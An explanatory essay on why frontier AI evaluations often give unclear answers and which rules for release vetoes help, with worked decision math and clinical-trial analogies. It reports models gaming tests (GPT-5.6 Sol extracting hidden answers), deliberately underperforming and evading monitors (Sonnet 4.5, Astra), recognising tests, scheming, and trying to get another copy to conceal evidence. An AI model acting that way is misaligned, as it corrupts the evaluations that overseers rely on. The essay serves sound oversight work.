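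This makes the accuracy bonus especially risky to copy. Gujarat could pay auditors for matching an independent reading because the reading measured the pollution itself. If a fund paid AI evaluators for matching each other, it would discourage the one who noticed something the others had missed. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", which would set standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could judge whether an evaluator had used sound methods and reported everything it found, without having to punish an honest evaluator for disagreeing with the rest.

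## Why do frontier AI evaluations often give no clear answer?

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it is above or below some level of danger, and current tests often can't show this. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got estimates of 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours for the same ability. All three came from the same test runs and differed only in how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

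More and harder tests would reduce some of this doubt. But people can also disagree about what a score means, or about whether to accept a risk even when they agree on how serious it is. Someone with a veto needs to know which problem they have, because another month of testing helps only if there is too little evidence.

### Too few hard tasks

METR estimates a model's "time horizon" by giving it tasks, mostly in software, and working out how long each would take a human expert. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It measures task difficulty, and doesn't mean that the model can work alone for that long. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

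In January 2026 the test suite had 228 tasks, and only 31 of them took eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In a later note on its methods, METR (2026) calculated that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours could plausibly take anywhere from 3 to 48 hours. No task in the suite is listed at more than 30 hours.

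With so few long tasks, a handful of them can change the result. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. The model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on them, so both numbers are defensible.

METR had a similar problem in March 2026 with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

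A wide interval doesn't always prevent a decision. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from 2025, ran from 75 to 350 minutes. The top was almost five times the bottom, but both were low enough for METR to call the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. Suppose a rule blocked any model whose time horizon was above a fixed limit. Taking METR's intervals at face value, the rule would give these answers:

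| Model and scoring | Estimated range | Above 8 hours? | Above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | No | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 8.5 to 55 hours | Yes | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 5 to 40 hours | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR discards cheating attempts | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Yes | Yes |

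A veto-holder could have blocked Mythos Preview with some confidence under an 8-hour limit, but under a 24-hour limit the test would have given them no good basis for blocking or allowing its release.

Adding tasks makes estimates of a model's abilities more precise. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But models improve while evaluators write new tasks. METR (2026) reported that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after it introduced the measure.

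When tests become too easy for a model, developers have to rely more on opinion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on Opus 4.6's ability to work autonomously was a small survey of its own staff. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

### How scoring changes the result

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

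METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this is about the same as for Claude Opus 4.6, a model released months earlier. If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours. If METR discards the attempts with cheating, the estimate is 71 hours, but METR then has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the interval is so wide that its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

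Both ways of counting cheating make some sense. A model that finds a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it has shown a skill that could be useful in a cyberattack. Running the same tests again wouldn't settle which number to use. METR could fix the bugs and test the model again, or decide before testing how cheating should affect a release decision.

Less obvious choices matter too. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

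p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours, h is its 50% time horizon, and k is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and k is 0.6, roughly what METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply, the model should succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes and 37% of the time on tasks of 30 hours. The suite has almost no tasks long enough to check the second prediction.

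The same curve has to fit both easy and hard tasks, so better results on easy tasks can lower a model's time horizon. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve became steeper and reached 50% sooner. METR found that reasonable alternative curves lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 35%, which generally stayed within its published intervals. The choice about cheating had a much larger effect, since the 270-hour estimate is far above the 40-hour upper end of METR's standard interval.

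METR didn't consider any of its three numbers for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It still concluded that the model wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible, because other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. A veto-holder could reasonably have accepted this argument and not blocked the release over that danger. But the argument depends on scores that OpenAI supplied, and the long-term trend is least useful for detecting a model that has jumped ahead of it.

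### Tests that miss what a model can do

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers didn't find a way to bring it out. METR tries to avoid the second problem by practising on a small set of tasks before the main test. It uses these practice tasks to choose a "scaffold", the software that gives a model tools and manages its work.

Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on the scaffold used to test it. In one of Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had to make a piece of code run faster. The threshold was a 300-fold speedup, which Anthropic considered equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, more than double its result with the standard one. Someone who saw only the standard result would have concluded that the model was below the threshold.

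A model might also underperform on purpose. Apollo reported evidence that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had done so strategically. Anthropic looked for this in Opus 4.6 and found no explicit case. But it acknowledged in the model's system card, the document describing its tests before release, that the checks could easily miss subtle underperformance if the model didn't mention it in its reasoning.

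A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that the model lacks it. Testing with better scaffolds can narrow this gap, but testers can't try every method that a future user might find.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators also want to know how a model will behave when people use it for real work, but a model that can recognise a test may behave better during the test than in real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the audit group AVERI, argues that evaluators should now assume models can recognise tests and that this affects their results.

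The UK AI Security Institute spent three working days testing whether Opus 4.6 would sabotage AI safety research, and found no instance of it. The model's outputs mentioned that it might be in a test in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for two earlier Claude models, but the institute also found it was better than they were at telling tests from real use when asked. The institute warned that the model might behave differently in real use, or commit sabotage too rarely for the tests to catch. For example, if testers see no sabotage in 300 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), which is too high to ignore for a company that runs the model a million times a day.

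#### Apollo and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo received one early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, meaning extreme cases of the model acting against its developer's intentions. But the model often said that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo thought it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments, which would take a long time to develop. It therefore declined to give any formal assessment and stated in the system card that its testing shouldn't count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

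Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access. A veto-holder at that point couldn't have used Apollo's work to clear the model or to call it dangerous. Apollo had specifically ruled out reading "no egregious misalignment" as a pass.

METR later reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It also thought that the model's ability to recognise tests might have made Anthropic's alignment results less reliable, and pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that nobody deciding on the release in early February could have had.

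Apollo Research has since assessed other models, including Meta's Muse Spark. According to *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had seen before, but Apollo still reported findings. So test recognition doesn't always prevent an evaluator from reporting anything useful. As of August 2026, the list included no later Anthropic model, and Apollo gave no reason there.

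#### When a clean result is worrying

METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol shows another difficulty. OpenAI had told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to have another copy of itself conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, because that suggested OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR said it might become more worried if later models seemed to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

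A lower rate of misbehaviour could mean that a model is safer or that it hides problems better. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't show which is true. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, and Apollo wants access to models' internal workings so that evaluators don't have to rely on what a model says.

### From a test score to harm in the world

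Even an accurate score on a realistic test may be weak evidence about harm. AI models already do better than experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory procedure. But a novice trying to use that knowledge has to ask the right questions, understand the answers and do the work by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 participants worked in a physical laboratory, some with AI and some without. The researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI. Earlier hands-on studies were rare, and most were short or had ten participants or fewer.

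The trial found no significant difference on its main outcome, but its estimate of the factor by which AI help multiplied the success rate on a task ranged from 0.74 to 2.62. AI help might have reduced the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The result was inconclusive, and a veto-holder would have been wrong to read it as "no danger".

The uncertainty grows when a project has several steps. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a novice must complete three independent steps and has a 30% chance at each without AI, which gives a 2.7% chance of finishing. If AI help multiplies the chance at each step by 0.74, the chance of finishing falls to 1.1%. If it multiplies it by 2.62, the chance of finishing rises to 49%. A regulator would want to treat those two cases very differently.

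A trial with four times as many participants, about 600, would make the interval roughly half as wide on a proportional scale. If the central estimate stayed the same, the interval would run from about 1.0 to 1.9. But the trial tested models from mid-2025, and developers had released more capable ones by the time the results appeared. A veto-holder judging a new model would have to guess how much more it would help.

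Time horizons are also measured on tasks that differ from much real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear answers, while real work often depends on other people and on unwritten knowledge. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and expects their time horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work. A 16-hour time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't show that a model could carry out a 16-hour attack on a well-defended company. One of the measure's main creators has complained that people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support.

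### What more testing can't settle

Suppose everyone agreed that a model raised a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Some people would block the release because the risk had doubled. Others would allow it because the chance was still small and the model would also help medical researchers. Another trial wouldn't resolve this disagreement, which is about whether the risk is acceptable rather than how large it is.

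An evaluator could measure precisely how often a model "schemes", or covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend, and still not know how much scheming is too much. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4 because of scheming, and later compared that version with the one Anthropic released. The released model schemed about half as often when testers gave it no particular goal, but the rate didn't change significantly when they strongly pushed it towards one. Apollo says in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* that it is still uncertain whether its advice was adequate or overly cautious.

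METR criticised Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 for not saying how often, or in what way, the model would have to misbehave before Anthropic would conclude that it might have dangerous goals. If a company doesn't set this out beforehand, it can interpret almost any result as acceptable.

A veto-holder's questions therefore need different kinds of answers:

| Question | What would help answer it |
|---|---|
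| Is the time horizon above 24 hours? | More long tasks, with measured human times |
| Does cheating count as success? | A scoring rule written before the test, and tasks with fewer bugs |
| Does the model behave as well outside tests? | Deeper access, and records of real use |
| How much does the model help a novice? | A larger trial with current models |
| How much help is too much? | A decision by someone with the authority to make it |

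### What an audit's conclusion assumes

An evaluator also has to take some things on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusion, and so what they still have to assume. The access levels AL1 to AL3 don't describe this.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. The paper considers this the best of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. The paper's near-term goal for the leading companies is AAL-2, where the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. AAL-3 would require still fewer assumptions. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect the conclusion. Neither of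 the top two levels is feasible yet, so every veto-holder has to assume that the company hasn't seriously deceived its evaluator.

METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, holds only if OpenAI's other test scores were accurate and the model METR tested was the one OpenAI released. Readers also have to trust METR's statement that none of its conclusions changed because of OpenAI's review before publication.

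A high assurance level wouldn't mean that a model was safe, because an AAL-4 audit could find that the model was dangerous or that nobody could tell whether it was. Such an audit could have confirmed that OpenAI's test scores were genuine, but METR would still have had three possible answers for GPT-5.6 Sol and no task longer than 30 hours.

Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state its assumptions, so that the finding can lapse when those assumptions no longer hold, perhaps within days. For example, if an evaluator clears a model on the assumption that it has no internet access, the finding lapses when the developer gives the model a web browser.

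## How does a veto fail when the result is unclear, and which rules help?

A test that is usually right can still leave a veto-holder unsure whether to block a release. If dangerous models are rare, most of the models the test flags will be safe, and a few of those it clears will be dangerous. The test can't determine how much delay a given risk justifies, so the veto-holder has to decide.

Rules made before the test can help when the result is unclear. The most useful is probably one that allows a limited release, because it avoids a choice between blocking a model and letting everyone use it. But a limited release works only if the restrictions remove more of the danger than of the benefit, and the other rules have drawbacks too.

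### When a test result settles the decision

Suppose 5% of new models are dangerous, and a test catches 70% of those but wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would flag 35 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones. So 27% of the flagged models (35 of 130) would be dangerous, compared with 1.7% of the cleared models (15 of 870).

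Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, H the harm that blocking it would avoid if it is, and C the cost of blocking it. Releasing the model has an expected cost of p × H, and blocking it costs C. The veto-holder should therefore block if p × H is greater than C, which means:

p > C / H

In words, block if the probability of danger exceeds the cost of blocking divided by the harm avoided. (If delaying a dangerous model counts as costing nothing, the threshold becomes C / (C + H), which is almost the same when H is large.)

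If the harm is 20 times the loss from blocking, the threshold is 5%. A flagged model's risk is above that and a cleared model's is below it, so the decision follows the test result. If the harm is 100 times the loss, the threshold falls to 1%, and even a cleared model should wait. If it is 3 times the loss, the threshold rises to 33%, and even a flagged model should go ahead. The test result changes the decision only if the harm is between about 4 and 58 times the loss.

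The table gives the total cost for 1,000 models, counting each block as 1 unit.

| Harm avoided, compared with the cost of blocking | Release every model | Block every model | Follow the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 150 | 1,000 | 175 |
| 20 times | 1,000 | 1,000 | 430 |
| 100 times | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,630 |

Two people could accept every number in an evaluator's report and still disagree about the release, because one puts the harm at 3 times the cost and the other at 100 times. At either ratio, the veto-holder would do better to ignore the test, so the decision depends on how each person weighs the harm against the cost rather than on the evidence.

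H is the harm that blocking would avoid, which may be much less than the harm the model could do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a study of models with published weights, argues that withholding one model doesn't take the capability away from attackers who already have an adequate substitute. If a model could do harm 100 times as great as the cost of blocking it, but attackers could do 90% of that harm with a rival's model, the threshold rises from 1% to 10%. This is why it mattered whether older models could, as Anthropic reported, repeat what Amazon's researchers had got Claude Fable 5 to do.

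A test may also give no clear result. If this is equally likely for safe and dangerous models, the probability that the model is dangerous stays at 5%. But suppose 30% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones give unclear results, perhaps because dangerous models are better at recognising tests. An unclear result then raises the probability to 14%. A veto-holder should find out why a result is unclear before treating it as neutral.

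### What goes wrong

#### The model waits indefinitely

A veto-holder who wants the probability of danger below 1% will ask for another test if a model that passes the first still has a 1.7% probability of being dangerous. A second clean result would lower that to 0.6%, but only if the second test doesn't have the same blind spots as the first.

A veto-holder who wants proof that a danger is absent may never get it. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a test can show that a model has an ability but can't set an upper limit on what it can do. They cite a study in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave it better tools, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts.

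The June 2026 order against Fable did not last long, but it had no end date. The law firm Steptoe described it as a preview of a model disappearing "for an indefinite stretch without warning".

#### Approval becomes routine

In the example, 95 of the 130 flagged models are safe, so a veto-holder who blocks every flagged model will be wrong 73% of the time. Developers will complain about each mistake. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that evaluations that are too conservative risk "crying wolf". If the veto-holder stops acting on flags, the number of dangerous models released rises from 15 to 50 per 1,000, even though the test is as accurate as before.

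No outside evaluator has held a veto over a frontier model, so there are no examples of one approving releases out of habit. Gujarat's pollution auditors routinely approved factories, but mainly because the factories chose and paid them. An evaluator with no financial ties to the developer could still start approving releases routinely after repeated false alarms.

#### The two sides bargain over the threshold

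Once a result is known, each side can work out which threshold would give the answer it wants. A developer whose model has a 27% chance of being dangerous could avoid a veto without disputing the test, by persuading the veto-holder that a delay is a third as bad as the harm rather than a twentieth.

A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 shows how much can depend on wording. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI's own framework therefore called for special safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't seem to have put them in place before release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but accepted that its wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with the model.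 OpenAI may well have intended that reading all along, but a developer that explains its threshold on the day it releases a model can't easily show that it didn't choose the explanation to suit the release.

#### The deadline passes

If the rule is to release a model when the evaluator misses its deadline, the public gets a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous, three times that of a model that passed. Customers may not notice the difference, because both models have been through an evaluation.

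Claude Opus 4.6 is the closest real case, although no formal deadline applied. Apollo had too little time to reach a conclusion before Anthropic released the model, but Apollo at least said so publicly.

#### The experts disagree

In a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, Google DeepMind argued that one of its models lacked the abilities needed to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) sets out a counter-case based on the same evaluations. The reviewers objected that the company hadn't shown that the model was trying its best, that the tests of whether it understood its own situation were narrow, and that it wasn't clear what tools the model would have when in use. They also doubted that tests of outward behaviour could be enough on their own for such a high-stakes decision.

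Experts can also agree about how informative a test is but disagree about how likely danger was beforehand. Suppose one thinks 1% of new models are dangerous and another thinks 20% are. After a clean result, the first puts the probability of danger at 0.3% and the second at 7.7%. With a threshold of 5%, the first would release the model and the second would block it, even though neither misread the result.

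### Default rules and the burden of proof

If the default is to release a model, anyone who wants to stop the release has to show that the model is dangerous. Tests are fairly good at this, because a test in which a model breaks into a network shows that it can. If the default is to wait, the developer has to show that the model is safe, which tests alone can't do if Barnett and Thiergart are right.

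Requiring proof of safety would therefore block almost every release, while requiring proof of danger would allow any model whose dangers the tests missed. A more workable rule would require the developer to argue that the remaining risk is below a stated level. The developer could use evidence about safeguards, monitoring and who will have access, and the evaluator would judge whether the argument holds.

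The blocking rule also helps choose the default. Before any test, the model in the example has a 5% chance of being dangerous, so it should wait if the harm from a dangerous release is more than 20 times the loss from blocking. That threshold rises to 100 times for a minor update with a 1% chance of danger and falls to 5 times for a large jump in ability with a 20% chance. It would therefore make sense to release minor updates by default and hold major new models. Someone other than the developer would have to classify each model, since the developer would prefer to call its own a minor update.

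Either default can do harm when evaluators are slow. If they fail to finish 200 of the 1,000 models, releasing those 200 lets out 10 dangerous models, while holding them delays 190 safe ones. Releasing by default also rewards a developer for answering the evaluator's questions slowly. Waiting by default encourages the developer to answer quickly, but it lets an understaffed agency stop a model without ever giving a reason.

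### Thresholds fixed in advance

If both sides agree on a threshold before the test, neither can choose one to fit the result. They have to agree on the test, the score that counts, how to treat cheating or unclear attempts, and what happens next.

Such a threshold is hard to write. OpenAI's framework rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer, and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. A company less willing to accept the label could have questioned whether a browser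 and an operating system count as "many" systems.

Anthropic has had similar trouble. When it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it adds safeguards, the company said it had found its preset thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

It also matters who can change the threshold. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy. The policy had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A threshold in a contract or a law is harder for a developer to rewrite. But tests go out of date quickly, so a fixed threshold may soon measure the wrong thing. One compromise would be to allow changes between releases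 but not after testing of a model has begun.

#### Safety margins

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) calls for governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds, with a margin of safety for uncertainty. With such a margin, a model is flagged even if it scores somewhat below the level that would be dangerous.

Suppose a safety margin raises the share of dangerous models a test catches from 70% to 85%, but also raises the share of safe models it wrongly blocks from 10% to 25%. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the margin blocks 150 more models, of which an average of 7.5, or one in 20, are dangerous. The margin is therefore worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous model does more than 20 times as much harm as blocking a model.

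A safety margin can also cause confusion about what counts as a failure. Anthropic had set Fable's safeguards to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. It argues that the Amazon technique reached only this margin. The government treated the breach as grounds to withdraw the model. If a safeguard has a margin, the rule for stopping a release should specify whether reaching the margin is enough to trigger it.

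### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Medical researchers have dealt with a related problem for decades. During a large trial, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the results so far and can recommend ending the trial early, for instance because the treatment is harming patients. But each extra review increases the risk of mistaking random variation for a real effect. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5% level gives a false positive 5% of the time. Repeating that test at five evenly spaced points as the data accumulate gives at least one false positive about 14% of the time.

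Evaluators who test several versions of a model have the same problem. If a test wrongly flags 10% of safe models and its errors are independent, five checks on a safe model will produce at least one flag 41% of the time.

Researchers therefore fix "stopping boundaries" before a trial starts, which set how strong the evidence must be at each look. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* names three well-known kinds:

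- The Haybittle–Peto boundary requires very strong evidence at every early look.
- The Pocock boundary sets the same requirement at every look, including the last.
- The O'Brien–Fleming boundary is very strict early on and relaxes as data accumulate.

*Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis* describes a trial in pregnant women that used the O'Brien–Fleming method. Halfway through, the result had to be one that chance alone would produce no more than 0.31% of the time, compared with 4.97% at the end.

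Researchers can also use boundaries to decide when to give up. In a Ugandan trial of blood transfusions for cancer patients, *A randomized control trial to compare mortality*, a difference of more than 2.96 standard errors at the halfway point would have counted as a real effect. A difference of less than 0.33 would have suggested that the trial was unlikely to find one. The researchers were to continue if the result fell between the two. By the three-quarter point, this middle range narrowed to between 1.29 and 2.36, so an unclear result became less likely as the evidence grew.

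#### Using a boundary on an AI model

In the invented release, a model without safeguards broke into a simulated network in 4 of 20 attempts. Suppose the developer and evaluator had agreed beforehand that a 5% success rate was tolerable, planned 60 attempts, and used the 0.31% level for a check after the first 20. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 4 or more successes in 20 would be about 1.6%, and the chance of 5 or more would be about 0.26%. Only the second is below 0.31%, so five successes would block the release at once, while four would mean finishing the other 40 attempts, and the two sides would not have to argue about what "4 of 20" means.

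A strict early boundary takes more time, because evaluators must keep testing when they already have fairly good evidence. Some trials deliberately make stopping even harder. *Effect of intermediate care on mortality following emergency abdominal surgery* describes a trial in which the committee could advise stopping only after two successive analyses had each given a result that chance would produce less than 0.1% of the time.

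Stopping boundaries in clinical trials make it hard to stop early because a chance early result could end a useful trial. AI evaluators would probably want a different balance. If a release could cause a catastrophe, it makes more sense to hold the model on moderate evidence and require strong evidence to clear it.

*When Should an AI Workflow Release?* (2026) finds a similar trade-off in rules for when an AI system should hand over code it has written and checked. On tasks where the system had no acceptable answer, a rule based on its confidence at a single moment handed over code 77% of the time. A rule that waited for sustained evidence did better but took longer. Never handing over code would have avoided these mistakes but made the system useless.

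Stopping boundaries account only for chance. If a model recognises a simulated network and holds back, another 40 attempts will measure its behaviour in the simulation more precisely but still miss the danger. Boundaries also don't determine who decides to stop. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, tells researchers to name in advance who will make that final decision. In the trial of pregnant women, the committee advised and a steering group decided.

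### Holds with an end date

A time-limited hold gives evaluators time to run a better test, and it ends even if they learn nothing. The FRONTIER bill's stop orders work this way.

More time for testing is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose a flagged model has a 27% chance of being dangerous, and a second test is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors. If the second test also flags the model, the probability rises to 72%. If it clears the model, the probability falls to 11%. When releasing a dangerous model would do 20 times as much harm as blocking the release, blocking is justified above a 5% chance of danger. Both probabilities exceed that threshold, so the model should be blocked whatever the second test shows, and holding the release to run it achieves nothing. When the harm is only 5 times as great, the threshold is 20%, and a clean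 second result would justify a release. An evaluator who asks for more time should therefore have to state which result would lead it to clear the model.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a hold before general release, during which people who defend computer systems can use a new model and attackers can't. The developer bears the cost of waiting but gets only part of the benefit, so it may choose a shorter hold than would be best for society. The paper reports finding no public data on the cost of delay, so it uses a range of values. It doesn't recommend a number of days, and any fixed period in a law is partly a guess.

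Holds also help competitors. Critics of the Fable order argued that it gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). If an authority can keep renewing a hold without new evidence, the end date does little to prevent an indefinite delay.

### Limited release

A veto-holder can also allow a limited release, either to some users or with some functions switched off. Suppose a complete block costs C, and a full release has probability p of causing harm H. If the restrictions cost 40% as much as a block and remove 80% of the harm, limited release has an expected cost of 0.4 × C + 0.2 × p × H. It is better than full release if p is more than half of C / H, and better than a block if p is less than three times C / H.

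| Harm avoided, compared with the cost of blocking | Flagged model (27%) | Untested model (5%) | Cleared model (1.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Limited release | Full release | Full release |
| 20 times | Block | Limited release | Full release |
| 100 times | Block | Block | Limited release |

When the harm is 3 times the cost, ignoring a flag no longer makes sense. At 100 times, a clean result is enough for some people to start using the model. The test therefore matters again in both cases, where the veto-holder would have done better to ignore it. Limited release also suits a model with an unclear result when the harm is about 20 times the cost.

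Limited release loses its advantage if the restrictions work badly. If they remove only 40% of the harm and still cause 40% of the losses that a block would, limited release is never better than the better of full release and a block. An evaluator would therefore need to test the restrictions as well as the model. Limited release also has to happen on the developer's own service, since anyone who downloads the weights can ignore the restrictions.

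*Who Does Withholding Delay?* finds that giving defenders a model first gives them a head start only if they use it before attackers get a substitute. A bank with early access gains little if it takes six months to fix the flaws the model finds and a rival model comes out after three.

When the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers" (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). OpenAI also said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default" (NDTV Profit). The company has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but it is reasonable to worry that a temporary list of approved customers could become permanent. The terms of a limited release could state from the start what evidence would end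 the restrictions.

### When nobody can rule the danger out

OpenAI took a different approach to an unclear result in August 2026. After several days of testing Astra, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that this was a preliminary assessment, not a classification. Even so, OpenAI began to act as if Astra might be that dangerous. It paused any internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security controls, monitored all use of the model as an agent, and planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations.

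OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while the model's abilities were in doubt. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded that Astra was Critical, and it began releasing the model two days later. Some training also stopped because of the attack on Hugging Face, so the doubt doesn't account for all of the delay.

Requiring safeguards when a result is unclear gives the developer a reason to resolve the question quickly, and the developer can begin useful work before anyone knows the answer. If an unclear result instead lets the developer carry on, it gains from leaving the question open. Anthropic has also required safeguards when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. In OpenAI's case, later tests supported the early warning, but one success can't show how often such warnings would be false alarms.

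Much of the burden falls on users. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, including work that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. Altman said OpenAI didn't think it was a good strategy "to keep powerful models to a chosen few", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model* (2026).

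"Cannot rule out" also leaves a threshold unstated. In the worked example, a cleared model still has a 1.7% chance of being dangerous. If ruling out danger means getting the probability below 2%, only the 130 flagged models would need extra safeguards, but if it means below 1%, all 1,000 would. As models improve and tests get easier for them, developers may be unable to rule out danger in any new model. A precautionary rule should therefore state what evidence would be enough to avoid the safeguards.

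Future models may make that evidence harder to get. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI found this mainly by instructing the model to do it, and found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

OpenAI also decided for itself that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. A precautionary rule settles whether a developer needs stronger safeguards, but someone still has to judge whether those safeguards work.

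### Rules for several evaluators

Suppose two evaluators test the same models, each flags 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If either evaluator can block a release, they block 91% of dangerous models (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) and 19% of safe ones (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). If both must flag a model to block it, they block 49% of dangerous models (0.7 × 0.7) and 1% of safe ones (0.1 × 0.1).

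With three evaluators, a developer and a regulator could also require any two to agree. The last three columns again give the total loss for 1,000 models, counting each block as 1 unit.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | False alarms | Cost if harm is 3 times | 20 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluator | 70% | 10% | 175 | 430 | 1,630 |
| Either of two | 91% | 19% | 240 | 316 | 676 |
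| Both of two | 49% | 1% | 111 | 544 | 2,584 |
| Two of three | 78% | 3% | 98 | 282 | 1,146 |

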